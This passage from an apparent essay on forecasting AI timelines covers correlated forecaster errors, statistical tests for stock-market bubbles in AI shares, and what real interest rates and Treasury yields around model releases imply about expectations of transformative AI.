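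Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Wiblin mentions a senior employee at an AI company who told him he had lengthened his own timeline because the gains from reasoning models were narrow. That is only one anonymous person, but he had little to gain by saying it.

### Counting independent sources

Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. If each forecast has an error variance of σ², the average of all n has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m fully independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the group is worth:

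m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasts whose errors are correlated at 0.6 are worth 20/12.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more people hardly helps, because m, the equivalent number of independent forecasts, can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7. Five forecasts whose errors are correlated at only 0.2 are worth more, about 2.8. A forecaster should therefore look for someone who uses a different method or different data, even if that person has a less impressive reputation.

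We need to check whether forecasters' errors are correlated, not just their forecasts, because accurate forecasts also agree with each other. Nobody knows the errors in AGI forecasts yet, but we can study short-term questions that the same people have answered. Wiblin describes a group of forecasters, most of them fairly optimistic about AI, who made predictions at the start of 2025. Their average forecasts of benchmark scores were about right, but they expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached about $30 billion. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, so it could not remove this one, which most of the group shared.

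Where no such record exists, the forecaster has to guess ρ and should try more than one value. Twenty forecasts are equivalent to 3.0 independent ones if ρ is 0.3 and to 1.2 if it is 0.8. In the early months of 2026, every forecaster on FutureSearch's chart who changed their AGI date moved it earlier. A high ρ seems more realistic for that period, because they had all seen the same few releases and many of them read one another. They might still have been right, but their agreement was little more evidence than the opinion of one well-informed person.

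## Dating the peak of a boom

Economists have several ways of recognising a boom, but none has a good record of predicting when it will end. When many investors believe the same story about AI, share prices rise, and commentators begin predicting when they will fall. Some people treat these predictions as forecasts about the technology because they assume AI shares will crash when AI progress stalls. Using the predictions this way requires a method for dating a price peak in advance and a reason to think capability peaks at the same time.

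### Testing for explosive prices

The best-known test comes from Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, and economists call it PSY after their initials. It looks for explosive behaviour, meaning growth faster than a random walk allows. In a random walk, next month's value is this month's value plus an unpredictable change. In an explosive series, the higher the value gets, the faster it rises. PSY uses the regression

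Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + ψ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + ψₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

Here y is the series, often a share price divided by the dividend, and Δy is its monthly change. The ψ terms allow for short-lived momentum, and ε is noise. The series is a random walk if β is zero, tends to return to an average if β is negative, and is explosive if β is positive. For example, with β at 0.03 and no constant, momentum or noise, a price-dividend ratio of 40 would rise to 57 after one year and 81 after two.

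Economists usually run this regression to test whether β is below zero. PSY is a right-tailed test, so it tests whether β is above zero. The test statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error. A statistic above the critical value, which random walks exceed only 5% of the time, indicates explosive behaviour. Ordinary statistical tables don't apply to random walks, so researchers simulate thousands of them to find the critical values.

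A single regression over a long history can miss a bubble, because a boom followed by a crash looks like a series returning to its average. PSY therefore searches over many windows. The analyst fixes an end date, runs the regression on every window that ends there and meets a minimum length, and keeps the largest statistic, then moves the end date forward a month and repeats. Phillips and his colleagues studied 1,680 months of American share prices, from 1871 to 2010, with a minimum window of 36 months, which gives about 1.35 million windows. A search this wide will produce some high values by chance, so the critical value has to be higher. With a minimum window of 10% of the data, it is 2.14, compared with 1.49 for an earlier version of the test in which every window starts at the first observation.

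Analysts date an explosive episode using the largest statistic for each end date. The episode starts in the first month when that statistic rises above its critical value, and ends in the first later month when it falls below. Analysts can also require a minimum duration, such as a year, to exclude blips.

In the American data, the test picked out episodes around the crashes of 1929 and 1987, the post-war boom in 1954 and the dot-com boom. It also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974. Accelerating rises and accelerating falls both produce a positive β, so an analyst has to check which way prices were moving.

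The PSY test can't predict a peak. During a boom it can show that prices are accelerating, but it can't date the end of that acceleration until afterwards.

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied PSY to the Nasdaq stock market and the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Their data ran from January 2017 to January 2025, and they controlled for market and industry movements when testing the individual companies. They found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in all seven companies. From December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, they found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in every company except Apple.

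Much of this growth was close to the boundary between a random walk and an explosive series. Basele and his colleagues found "mildly explosive" growth, which is further from that boundary, for Nvidia and Tesla in 2017–2021. Nvidia and Microsoft also had the longest episodes in those years, so the test flagged Nvidia well before the current AI boom. A follow-up paper, *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), again finds exuberance in most of the seven companies, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia. It warns that index fund investors may be less diversified than they think.

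### When a fair price looks explosive

Phillips and his colleagues acknowledge that changes in fundamentals, such as a changing discount rate, can also make prices explosive. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem is severe whenever a major new technology arrives, which is when people most want to test for a bubble.

In their model, dividends normally grow at a steady rate. A new technology adds δₜ to that growth in year t, and the extra growth has the shape of a hump. It starts small, increases as companies adopt the technology, and fades once adoption is complete. With no bubble, the price is

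log price = log dividend + C + Tₜ

where C is a constant and T is the discounted value of the extra growth still to come:

Tₜ = δₜ₊₁ + ρδₜ₊₂ + ρ²δₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor ρ is about 0.97 a year for American shares. Comparing one year's T with the next gives

Tₜ = (Tₜ₋₁ − δₜ)/ρ

Before the technology starts to raise dividends, δ is zero, so T grows by a factor of 1/ρ, or about 3% a year, simply because the gains are getting closer. In the same model, a bubble must also grow by a factor of 1/ρ on average, so price data alone can't distinguish the two at this stage.

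Suppose T is 0.40 ten years before the gains begin. The price-dividend ratio is then e^0.40, or 1.49, times its normal level. By the time the gains begin, T has grown to 0.54 and the ratio is 1.72 times normal. As the gains arrive, T falls to zero and the ratio returns to normal. Investors made no mistake, and dividends are permanently higher, even though a chart of the ratio looks like a bubble and a collapse.

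Chen and her colleagues simulated bubble-free price histories like this, based on post-war American data. A reliable test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of them. PSY gave one in every sample when they applied it to the price-dividend ratio, and in 93% when they used log prices with a straight-line trend removed. Removing the trend doesn't solve the problem because a hump in growth bends the path of prices, which a straight line can't follow. False alarms fell to 5% or less when they subtracted the true technology component, which nobody knows outside a simulation.

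These failure rates depend on the size of the hump. In another simulation with the price-dividend ratio, PSY gave false alarms in only 10.4% of samples, or 29.0% when investors had to learn about the technology as it developed. The simulations therefore show that PSY can mistake a large technological gain for a bubble, but not that AI will raise dividends by that much.

For real data, Chen and her colleagues estimate the fair price from productivity, investment in information technology (IT) and patent grants. They measure how the Nasdaq was related to these variables in a period they assume had no bubble, use that relationship to project later prices, and apply PSY to the gap between actual and projected prices.

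For the dot-com boom, the relationship was estimated from 1975–1990 data. Before the adjustment, the PSY test flagged May 1996 and then November 1999 to March 2000. After it, only December 1999 to March 2000 remained. For the AI boom, the relationship was estimated from 2006–2019 data, and the test found no explosive behaviour in 2020–2025. The test statistic was −0.275, below the 10% critical value of 1.810. On average, the Nasdaq was about 17% below its estimated fair price.

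The contrast between the two booms is weaker than it looks. The adjusted dot-com result is significant only at the 10% level, and it disappears if the estimation period ends two years earlier or later. A test that barely detects the dot-com bubble could easily miss a smaller one. Ordinary PSY found no AI signal in the Nasdaq data either, so the adjustment didn't remove one. The adjustment made more difference to individual companies. PSY flagged Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia before the adjustment for each company's revenue and research spending, but only Tesla and Apple afterwards.

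There is also a more fundamental reason why the AI result doesn't rule out a bubble. High share prices help companies to pay for data centres, which count as IT investment and so raise the estimate of the fair price. If b is the size of the bubble and k is the share of it that feeds into the estimate in this way, the test sees only

(1 − k)b + noise

In the AI-era estimates, a 1% rise in IT investment goes with a rise of about 2.1% in the fair price. Suppose shares are 30% overpriced, and this has led companies to invest 10% more in IT. The estimated fair price then rises by 23%, so the shares appear only 6% overpriced.

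If k is between zero and one, this feedback can hide a bubble but can't produce a false sign of one. An explosive gap that survives the adjustment is therefore fairly strong evidence of a bubble. Finding no such gap limits only how large the part of a bubble that hasn't fed into investment, productivity or patents could be. Because the test looks for acceleration, it could also miss shares that became overpriced some time ago and have stayed that way.

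### Why the tests disagree about AI

*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) gets a different answer using SV-ADF, a test that allows for changes in volatility (the size of day-to-day price swings). AI shares go through calm and turbulent periods, and a test that assumes constant volatility can mistake turbulence for explosive growth.

Sarkar and Wells examined daily prices for twelve companies. For 2022–2026, the predecessor of PSY flagged bubbles in eleven of them, a result they consider implausible. SV-ADF flagged six: Alphabet and five of the six companies in their semiconductor and AI infrastructure group. Three of these bubbles were still under way, with TSMC's starting in September 2025 and Alphabet's and Micron's in October 2025.

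| Study | Data | What it adjusts for | Nasdaq during the AI boom | Companies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | January 2017 to January 2025 | Market and industry movements, for individual companies | Bubble | All of the Magnificent Seven except Apple, from December 2022 |
| Chen and colleagues | Monthly index prices, 1975 to 2025 | Technology measures for the index; revenue and research spending for companies | No explosive behaviour, with or without the adjustment | Tesla and Apple |
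| Sarkar and Wells | Daily prices up to 2026 | Changing volatility | No explosive behaviour | Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron, in 2022–2026 |

No company appears in all three lists. One reason is that SV-ADF does not account for fundamental value. Sarkar and Wells date the start of Nvidia's episode to November 2023, when the company reported unexpectedly high earnings, and link Micron's to a shortage of the memory chips that AI needs. Both are good reasons for a share price to rise, and Chen and her colleagues try to subtract such gains before testing. Explosive growth in a few companies can also be undetectable in an index, which averages it with everything else. The studies probably disagree about the Nasdaq itself because they use different periods and test settings.

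The SV-ADF results are also less certain than the list of companies suggests. Sarkar and Wells use roughly a 10% significance level, so twelve tests would produce about one false alarm on average if there were no bubbles. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each company's rate of explosive growth. Most of the intervals include a random walk, and only Micron's lies entirely in the explosive range.

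The dates are also unreliable. Sarkar and Wells put Nvidia's episode at November 2023 to September 2024 in one part of the paper and January to August 2024 in another. Neither end date was the peak, because Nvidia's shares rose to $147 in November 2024. By March 2026 the company was the most valuable of the twelve, at $4.49 trillion.

Even for the dot-com boom, the start date depends on the test used. The SV-ADF test dates it to April 1995, while the PSY test dates the start of the main episode to November 1999. Someone who sold in April 1995 would have left the market almost five years before the peak.

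### How often steep rises end in crashes

A simpler approach is to look at what happened after similar booms. The economist Eugene Fama has argued that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles in advance. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tests this on American industries whose share prices had risen steeply over two years. An industry qualified only if its return passed a threshold both in total and after subtracting the market's return. The paper defines a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

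| Two-year return | Number of cases | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% |
| 75% or more | 77 | 36% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% |
| 125% or more | 21 | 76% |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% |

By comparison, an average industry had a 14% chance of crashing in any two-year period. Outside the United States, half of the 107 industries that had doubled in this way crashed, compared with a normal rate of 24%.

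Fama was right, however, that after an American industry's shares had doubled, their average return over the next two years was about the same as the market's. Some industries kept rising, and those that crashed often rose a good deal more first. Health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year on average for another three years.

For the 21 industries that crashed, the peak came six months after the first signal on average, and prices rose another 30% in that time. But the average hides a wide spread. Of the 40 industries that doubled:

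- nine peaked within three months and then crashed
- ten peaked four to twelve months later and then crashed
- two peaked more than a year later and then crashed
- nineteen did not crash within the two-year period.

Computer hardware was the slowest to peak. It passed the threshold in March 1999, rose another 113% over 17 months, and then fell by 68%.

Greenwood and his colleagues also found features that made a crash more likely, including rising volatility, more companies issuing new shares, faster gains among young companies than old ones, and a price rise that had recently accelerated. Fast sales growth didn't distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't. So although strong revenue at AI companies supports a higher valuation, it is not much reassurance against a crash.

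These figures are the best available starting point for predicting an AI crash, but they come from few independent cases. Four of the 40 came from the dot-com boom, and another four from 1928 and 1929. The figures also apply only to whole industries with at least ten companies, so Nvidia's eightfold rise between January 2023 and November 2024 doesn't by itself justify an 80% chance of a crash. A forecaster would first have to calculate how much the whole chip industry had risen and by how much it had beaten the market.

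### Methods that try to predict the peak

Log-periodic models do produce a date. Physicists and economists developed them from the idea that a bubble feeds on itself, so prices grow faster and faster while swinging up and down at shorter and shorter intervals. The standard formula is

log price = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

Here t is the current date and t_c is the critical date, when the pattern has to end. With B below zero and m between zero and one, growth becomes steeper as t_c approaches. The cosine adds the swings. If ω is about 9, each swing takes half as long as the last, so high points might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before t_c.

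The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many different price histories. Wang and Chen caution that it needs careful calibration. A close fit to past prices is therefore weak evidence that t_c is right, and the model has to be judged by its forecasts.

In *Magnificent 7*, Grobys (2025) fitted a model to share prices up to 17 January 2025, found strong evidence of bubbles in four of the seven companies, and forecast "regime changes" between February and June. Technology shares fell sharply in April, after the US government announced large tariffs, but recovered within months. Grobys treats policy interventions as outside shocks that his model doesn't include, so the fall shouldn't count as a successful prediction. The forecast is hard to score because a regime change can mean either a crash or slower growth, but it was wrong if it meant the end of the boom.

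One forecast is too few to judge log-periodic models by. To assess them, researchers would have to publish every forecast before the date it predicts and count the failures along with the successes. Until they do, a critical date from one of these models shouldn't change a forecast much.

Each year Gartner, a technology research company, publishes a "hype cycle" that places new technologies on a curve. The curve climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises gently to a plateau. Gartner estimates how many years each technology will take to reach the plateau, but it gives no date for the peak and no unit for the curve's height, so its placements are hard to prove wrong.

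Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in August 2023. Selling AI shares then would have been much too early, since SV-ADF dates the start of Nvidia's explosive episode to at least three months later. Gartner was describing expectations, not share prices, but the mood swings of 2025 and early 2026 show that expectations didn't peak once and then fade either. The hype cycle reasonably describes what often happens to new technologies, but it hasn't been shown to date a peak in advance.

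### Current predictions of a crash

American shares are expensive by historical standards. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in August that the Shiller price-earnings ratio, which compares prices with average earnings over the previous ten years, was 41. Its long-run average is about 17, and it reached 44 in December 1999. The same article warned that bubbles often grow larger and last longer than people expect. Robert Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and Greenwood and his colleagues recount that prices then doubled before they fell.

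In September 2026, CBS News reported a guess by the research firm Capital Economics that the AI bubble would start to burst in 2027. If an AI-related industry had just doubled relative to the market, its chance of peaking within the next twelve months and then crashing would be 48%, based on the historical record (19 of the 40 industries). If it had risen by only 50%, its chance of crashing at any time in the next two years would be 20%. The guess is therefore plausible, but the record of these methods doesn't justify much confidence in any particular year.

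The prediction would be easier to score if it specified which shares would fall and by how much. A forecaster could turn it into a question such as "Will an index of chip companies fall at least 40% from its highest point by the end of 2027?" and assign a probability.

Other predictions are vaguer. In June, JPMorgan analysts raised their year-end target for the S&P 500 share index from 7,600 to 7,800, but warned of a high probability of a "flash crash" in some of the most popular shares (Fortune, 2026). In August, a strategist predicted that chipmakers' "astronomical margins" would eventually crash (Fortune, 2026). The reported remarks gave no date for either event, so they help little in predicting when the boom will end.

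### Why a price peak is not a capability peak

Even a correctly dated peak would be weak evidence about AI capability, because share prices depend on investors' expectations of profit, which can fall while AI systems keep improving.

More capable AI has already caused some share prices to fall. Software companies' shares first rose on the idea that AI would make their products more useful, but then investors began to worry that AI agents would replace those products. Fortune (2026) reported that by late March 2026, Salesforce and ServiceNow had each lost about 30% of their value since the start of the year. Chipmakers' profits could also shrink if competitors learned to make equally good chips, which would make computing power cheaper for AI developers.

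Prices can even peak relative to dividends just as a technology begins to have a large effect. In the model that Chen and her colleagues use, T stops rising once the technology's yearly boost to dividend growth exceeds (1 − ρ)T. In the earlier example, with T at 0.54 and ρ at 0.97, that happens when the boost reaches about 1.6 percentage points a year. The price-dividend ratio falls from then on, although almost all of the gains are still to come, so the peak doesn't show that the technology has stopped progressing.

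Share prices also fell in the dot-com crash while internet traffic kept growing. Conversely, investors might keep buying AI shares for a year or more after capability gains had slowed, particularly if companies were still finding profitable uses for existing models. A forecaster who wants to know whether progress has slowed should run break tests on capability data instead of waiting for share prices to fall.

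## Inferring AI timelines from interest rates

Unlike a share, an inflation-protected government bond pays a fixed amount of purchasing power. If investors trust the government to pay, the bond's price depends only on how much they value future money. Transformative AI should change how much they value it, whichever companies make the profits. In the United States, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) show the real (after-inflation) interest rate for periods of up to 30 years.

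In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used real interest rates to argue against short timelines. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices already reflect the available information. People have little reason to save for 2045 if they expect to be far richer or dead by then. If many investors held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up real rates. But the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. The paper concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating it.

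### From a saving decision to an interest rate

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a longer paper from November 2023, they derive the result from a household's choice between spending and saving. If the household saves one more dollar, it gives up u′(C₀), the value of a little extra consumption today. Next year it gets back 1 + r dollars, where r is the real interest rate, and each of those will be worth u′(C₁). It counts that future benefit for less because it is impatient (a factor β) and because it may not survive (a probability s). When the household is saving the right amount, the cost and the benefit are equal:

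u′(C₀) = β × s × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

E is the average over possible futures. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich household than to a poor one, so u′ falls as consumption rises. A lower chance of survival or higher future consumption shrinks the right-hand side, so r has to rise to keep the two sides equal.

Economists usually assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ), where γ sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If the growth rate of consumption is normally distributed with mean g and variance v, the condition becomes approximately

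r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

Here ρ is the rate of time preference (how impatient people are) and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With log utility (γ = 1), 1% time preference, and no extinction risk or uncertainty, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and his colleagues use as their threshold for transformative growth, gives 31%. An extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises the rate by a point, just as an extra point of growth does.

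The last term has the opposite sign because people save more when they might turn out poor. If growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, uncertainty lowers the rate by only 0.02 points, but a standard deviation of 20 points would lower it by 2 points. So a technology could raise average growth and still reduce real rates if it made things much worse for some people or in some futures.

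The argument also fails if growth doesn't reduce the value of an extra dollar. That could happen if people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, or if AI keeps inventing things worth buying. In both cases extinction risk would still raise rates.

### Why a small chance barely shows

Suppose utility is logarithmic, time preference is 1% a year, and consumption grows 2% a year. A bond that pays one dollar of purchasing power in 30 years then costs e^(−0.3) × e^(−0.6) = e^(−0.9), or 41 cents, and yields 3%. If growth were certain to jump to 30% after year 10, people would be almost 500 times richer by year 30, so the bond would cost only e^(−6.5), or about 0.15 cents, and yield 21.67%.

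If the chance of the jump is p, the bond's price is the average of the two:

P = (1 − p)e^(−0.9) + p × e^(−6.5)

The yield is −ln(P)/30.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after year 10 | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% |
| 10% | 3.35% |
| 25% | 3.95% |
| 50% | 5.30% |
| 90% | 10.57% |
| 100% | 21.67% |

A 10% chance of a future in which the bond is nearly worthless lowers its price by about 10%, which adds 0.35 points a year to the yield over 30 years and brings it to 3.35%. Averaging the yields instead would give 4.87%, but that overstates the effect, because investors pay a price and each possible future can remove only its own share of it. A 10% chance of extinction after year 10 also gives 3.35%, so we can't distinguish riches from extinction by the yield alone.

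If investors went from ignoring explosive growth to giving it a 10% chance, the 30-year TIPS yield would move by 0.35 points, which is a small change for the bond market. Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026) puts the yield at 2.72% on 11 June 2026, and Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) puts it at 3.05% in mid-July, a rise of 0.33 points in about five weeks.

### Do growth expectations move real rates?

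Earlier studies had often found little connection between growth and real rates, or even a negative one. Most used short-term rates, which central banks adjust for other reasons, or estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds where they existed. For other countries, they took ordinary ten-year bond yields and subtracted professional forecasters' predictions of inflation, from a survey covering 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of each government's risk of default.

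Where they had data on inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth. With ordinary bonds, the difference was only 0.19 points. They trust comparisons of changes over time more, because these cancel out any lasting error in measuring a country's default risk. In those comparisons, an extra point of expected growth was associated with a rise in real rates of 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of the paper also finds a positive link between real rates and later growth.

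The 0.53 is an estimate of γ, about half the value in the example. With this estimate, 30% growth, if certain, would give a real rate of about 17% instead of 31%, which would still be unmistakable. The evidence for the link between growth and rates is weaker, since changes in expected growth never explained more than 10% of the changes in real rates. Chow and his colleagues also removed, as outliers, any changes in expected growth of more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys. A jump from 2% to 30% is 56 times that limit, and we can't tell from any country's history whether the relationship would hold that far.

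The evidence on mortality comes mostly from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills at around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people saved somewhat less where they were more afraid of nuclear war, though this is only a correlation. People may also respond differently to the risk of extinction. Someone who expects a 20% chance of extinction still has an 80% chance of needing a pension, and may sensibly plan only for the futures in which they are alive. The formula already allows for this, because it cuts the value of saving by a fifth rather than to zero.

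### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of real rates, so economists have also looked at how yields change around AI news. These event studies compare price changes around chosen dates with changes at other times. Andrews and Farboodi found that Treasury yields fell around the dates of 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The fall averaged more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. By Chow and his colleagues' argument, yields should instead rise on news that brings transformative AI closer.

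Yields move every day for other reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi needed to know how often random dates would give falls this large. They used two methods:

- **Permutation test.** They drew random trading days, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. This assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year.
- **Time-shift test.** They kept the releases in place and slid the series of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for companies that time their releases in response to each other, but it requires data from long after each release, so it leaves out those after 7 July 2025.

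Andrews and Farboodi tried windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release. The table shows p-values, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect. They corrected each p-value for having tested many bonds.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
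| The 17 where Metaculus's AGI date moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| The 13 where it moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Choosing the better of two windows doubles the chance of a false positive, so the permutation test's p-value for all 30 releases should be about 0.078 rather than 0.039. The result for the 17 releases with faster-than-expected progress remains significant after the same adjustment, with a p-value of 0.014. Yields and the Metaculus date also tended to move together from one release to the next, with a corrected p-value of 0.003 in the shorter window but 0.441 in the longer one.

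Some obvious alternative explanations don't account for the fall in long-term yields around AI model releases. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but the pattern remains when Andrews and Farboodi remove that date, or any other single date. It loses statistical significance when they remove some combinations of two or three dates. Yields also fell more around the 17 releases than around randomly chosen central bank meetings, inflation reports or bond auctions. The falls began 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Leaks could explain this early start, since METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

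Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that the result depends on which models are included. He added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the sample to 24 closed and 23 open releases. In the 15 trading days on each side of a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points. Around open releases, they rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. With all 47 releases together, the effect was close to zero. The fall around closed releases and the gap between closed and open held up well in his checks, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from chance.

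Björkegren also found no consistent difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, whereas such a difference was the central finding of Andrews and Farboodi. The papers use different lists of models, both small. Andrews and Farboodi say their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which release open models, so the choice to include such companies doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

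The third study is about the level of rates. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that would keep the economy steady once temporary shocks have passed. Estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, and some economists credit AI. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate during the three days around each of 26 AI release dates. If AI news had caused the rise, the total should be positive, but it was negative for all four estimates, ranging from −0.23 to −0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the natural rate also fell around the central bank's meetings, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

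Christensen and Rudebusch prefer three-day windows because a window of 31 or 61 days also includes much unrelated news. But if information about a model leaks two weeks early, a three-day window will miss it. Their AI windows cover only 75 of about 1,430 trading days, and investors could have learned more about AI from company earnings or using the models at work. Christensen and Rudebusch also found a mistake in Andrews and Farboodi's list, which dates Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 January 2025, although Google released it on 11 December 2024.

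### Why good news about AI might lower yields

By the formula, a falling real yield means lower expected growth, a lower chance of extinction or more uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi used a simplified version to estimate how much beliefs would have to change, and found that uncertainty explained very little. The average release would have had to lower expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome here is either extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters.

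Multiplied by 30 releases, these come to 1.47 and 2.93 points, which is hard to believe. If the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points, it must have started at 2.93% or more, or at least a 59% chance over 30 years. Such a risk would by itself have added 2.93 points to real rates, but the ten-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. The chance could have risen again between releases, but then we couldn't infer from the releases which way investors' beliefs were moving overall. Andrews and Farboodi also doubt that extreme outcomes are the whole explanation, partly because long-term ordinary Treasury bonds rose in price relative to TIPS around the releases. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should move their prices in proportion.

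The growth explanation implies that investors became much more pessimistic about the economy while AI improved rapidly. It is also hard to reconcile with *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which infers high growth expectations from technology companies' capital spending.

**Gains that go to other people.** The derivation uses one household to represent everyone, but the people who hold safe bonds may not be the ones who profit from AI. Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AI can automate most human labour (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the mechanism, wealth moves towards owners of risky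 assets, while buyers of safe bonds may lose labour income and expect to consume less.

Low yields are compatible with very short timelines if Maresca is right, but that conclusion depends heavily on his modeling assumptions. In his *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth because it will determine their share of AI's benefits, and the expectation of transformative AI raises one-year interest rates to 10–16% long before any breakthrough.

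**A savings glut.** In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, the gains from an AI boom go mostly to rich households, which save a larger share of their wealth. Their extra saving lowers interest rates, which helps support high share prices and more investment in AI. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one works even if nearly everyone expects to be better off.

Both explanations work only if the owners of AI companies get richer when a good model comes out. Andrews and Farboodi found that the share prices of the S&P 500 and Nvidia behaved much the same around model releases as around random dates. This is only weak evidence against both explanations, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the period. Björkegren's result is easier to reconcile with the two explanations, since a closed model concentrates profits in one company, while an open one lets many firms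 build on it, some of which will need to borrow.

Treasury yields include some compensation for the risk that the government's finances go wrong, and faster growth reduces that risk because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. The yield figure is rough, since a calculation at the end of the article uses 1.01 points instead. In their data, the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points in the three days around a release. By their estimate, investors would have needed to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 points a year to produce that drop, which is much easier to believe than a 0.049-point fall in expected growth.

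Other evidence counts against this explanation. If the debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the natural rate also fell, even though they remove much of the compensation for risk. The benefit would also disappear if Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

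Other economists still expect AI to raise rates because companies have to borrow to build data centres. A Reuters column of May 2026 quotes the Institute of International Finance and Barclays making this argument. Such borrowing may raise rates over the boom as a whole, but it doesn't explain why yields fall around releases.

None of these theories explains why yields fell when progress was faster than expected but didn't rise when it was slower. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases that showed slower progress weren't bad news. Around those 13 dates, Metaculus forecasters still raised their probability of human-level AI before 2040 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 around the other 17. Most of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023. After that, the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

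### What current yields allow

On 20 August 2026 the Treasury auctioned 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%. According to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), this was the highest yield at any such auction since 2001. The ten-year yield was 2.50% at an auction three weeks earlier. In November 2021, the 30-year yield was −0.44%.

To turn these yields into probabilities, we need to know what they would be if nobody expected transformative AI, and we don't know that. The table uses the same model as before, with several guesses. The second column uses the ten-year yield and a jump to 30% growth after five years, and the third uses the 30-year yield and the same jump after ten years.

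| Real yield without AI | Implied chance of a jump by about 2031 | Implied chance of a jump by about 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 59% |
| 1.14% (average 30-year yield on Multpl's record) | 17% | 42% |
| 2% | 6% | 25% |
| 3% | None | None |

Someone who thinks there is an even chance of explosive growth by 2031 therefore disagrees with the bond market under any of these guesses. In the model, that belief would add 4.7 percentage points to the ten-year yield. An estimate of 10% or 20% by 2036 is consistent with bond yields. Yields contain very little information about a jump in growth in the 2050s, because 30-year bonds would mature before it made people much richer.

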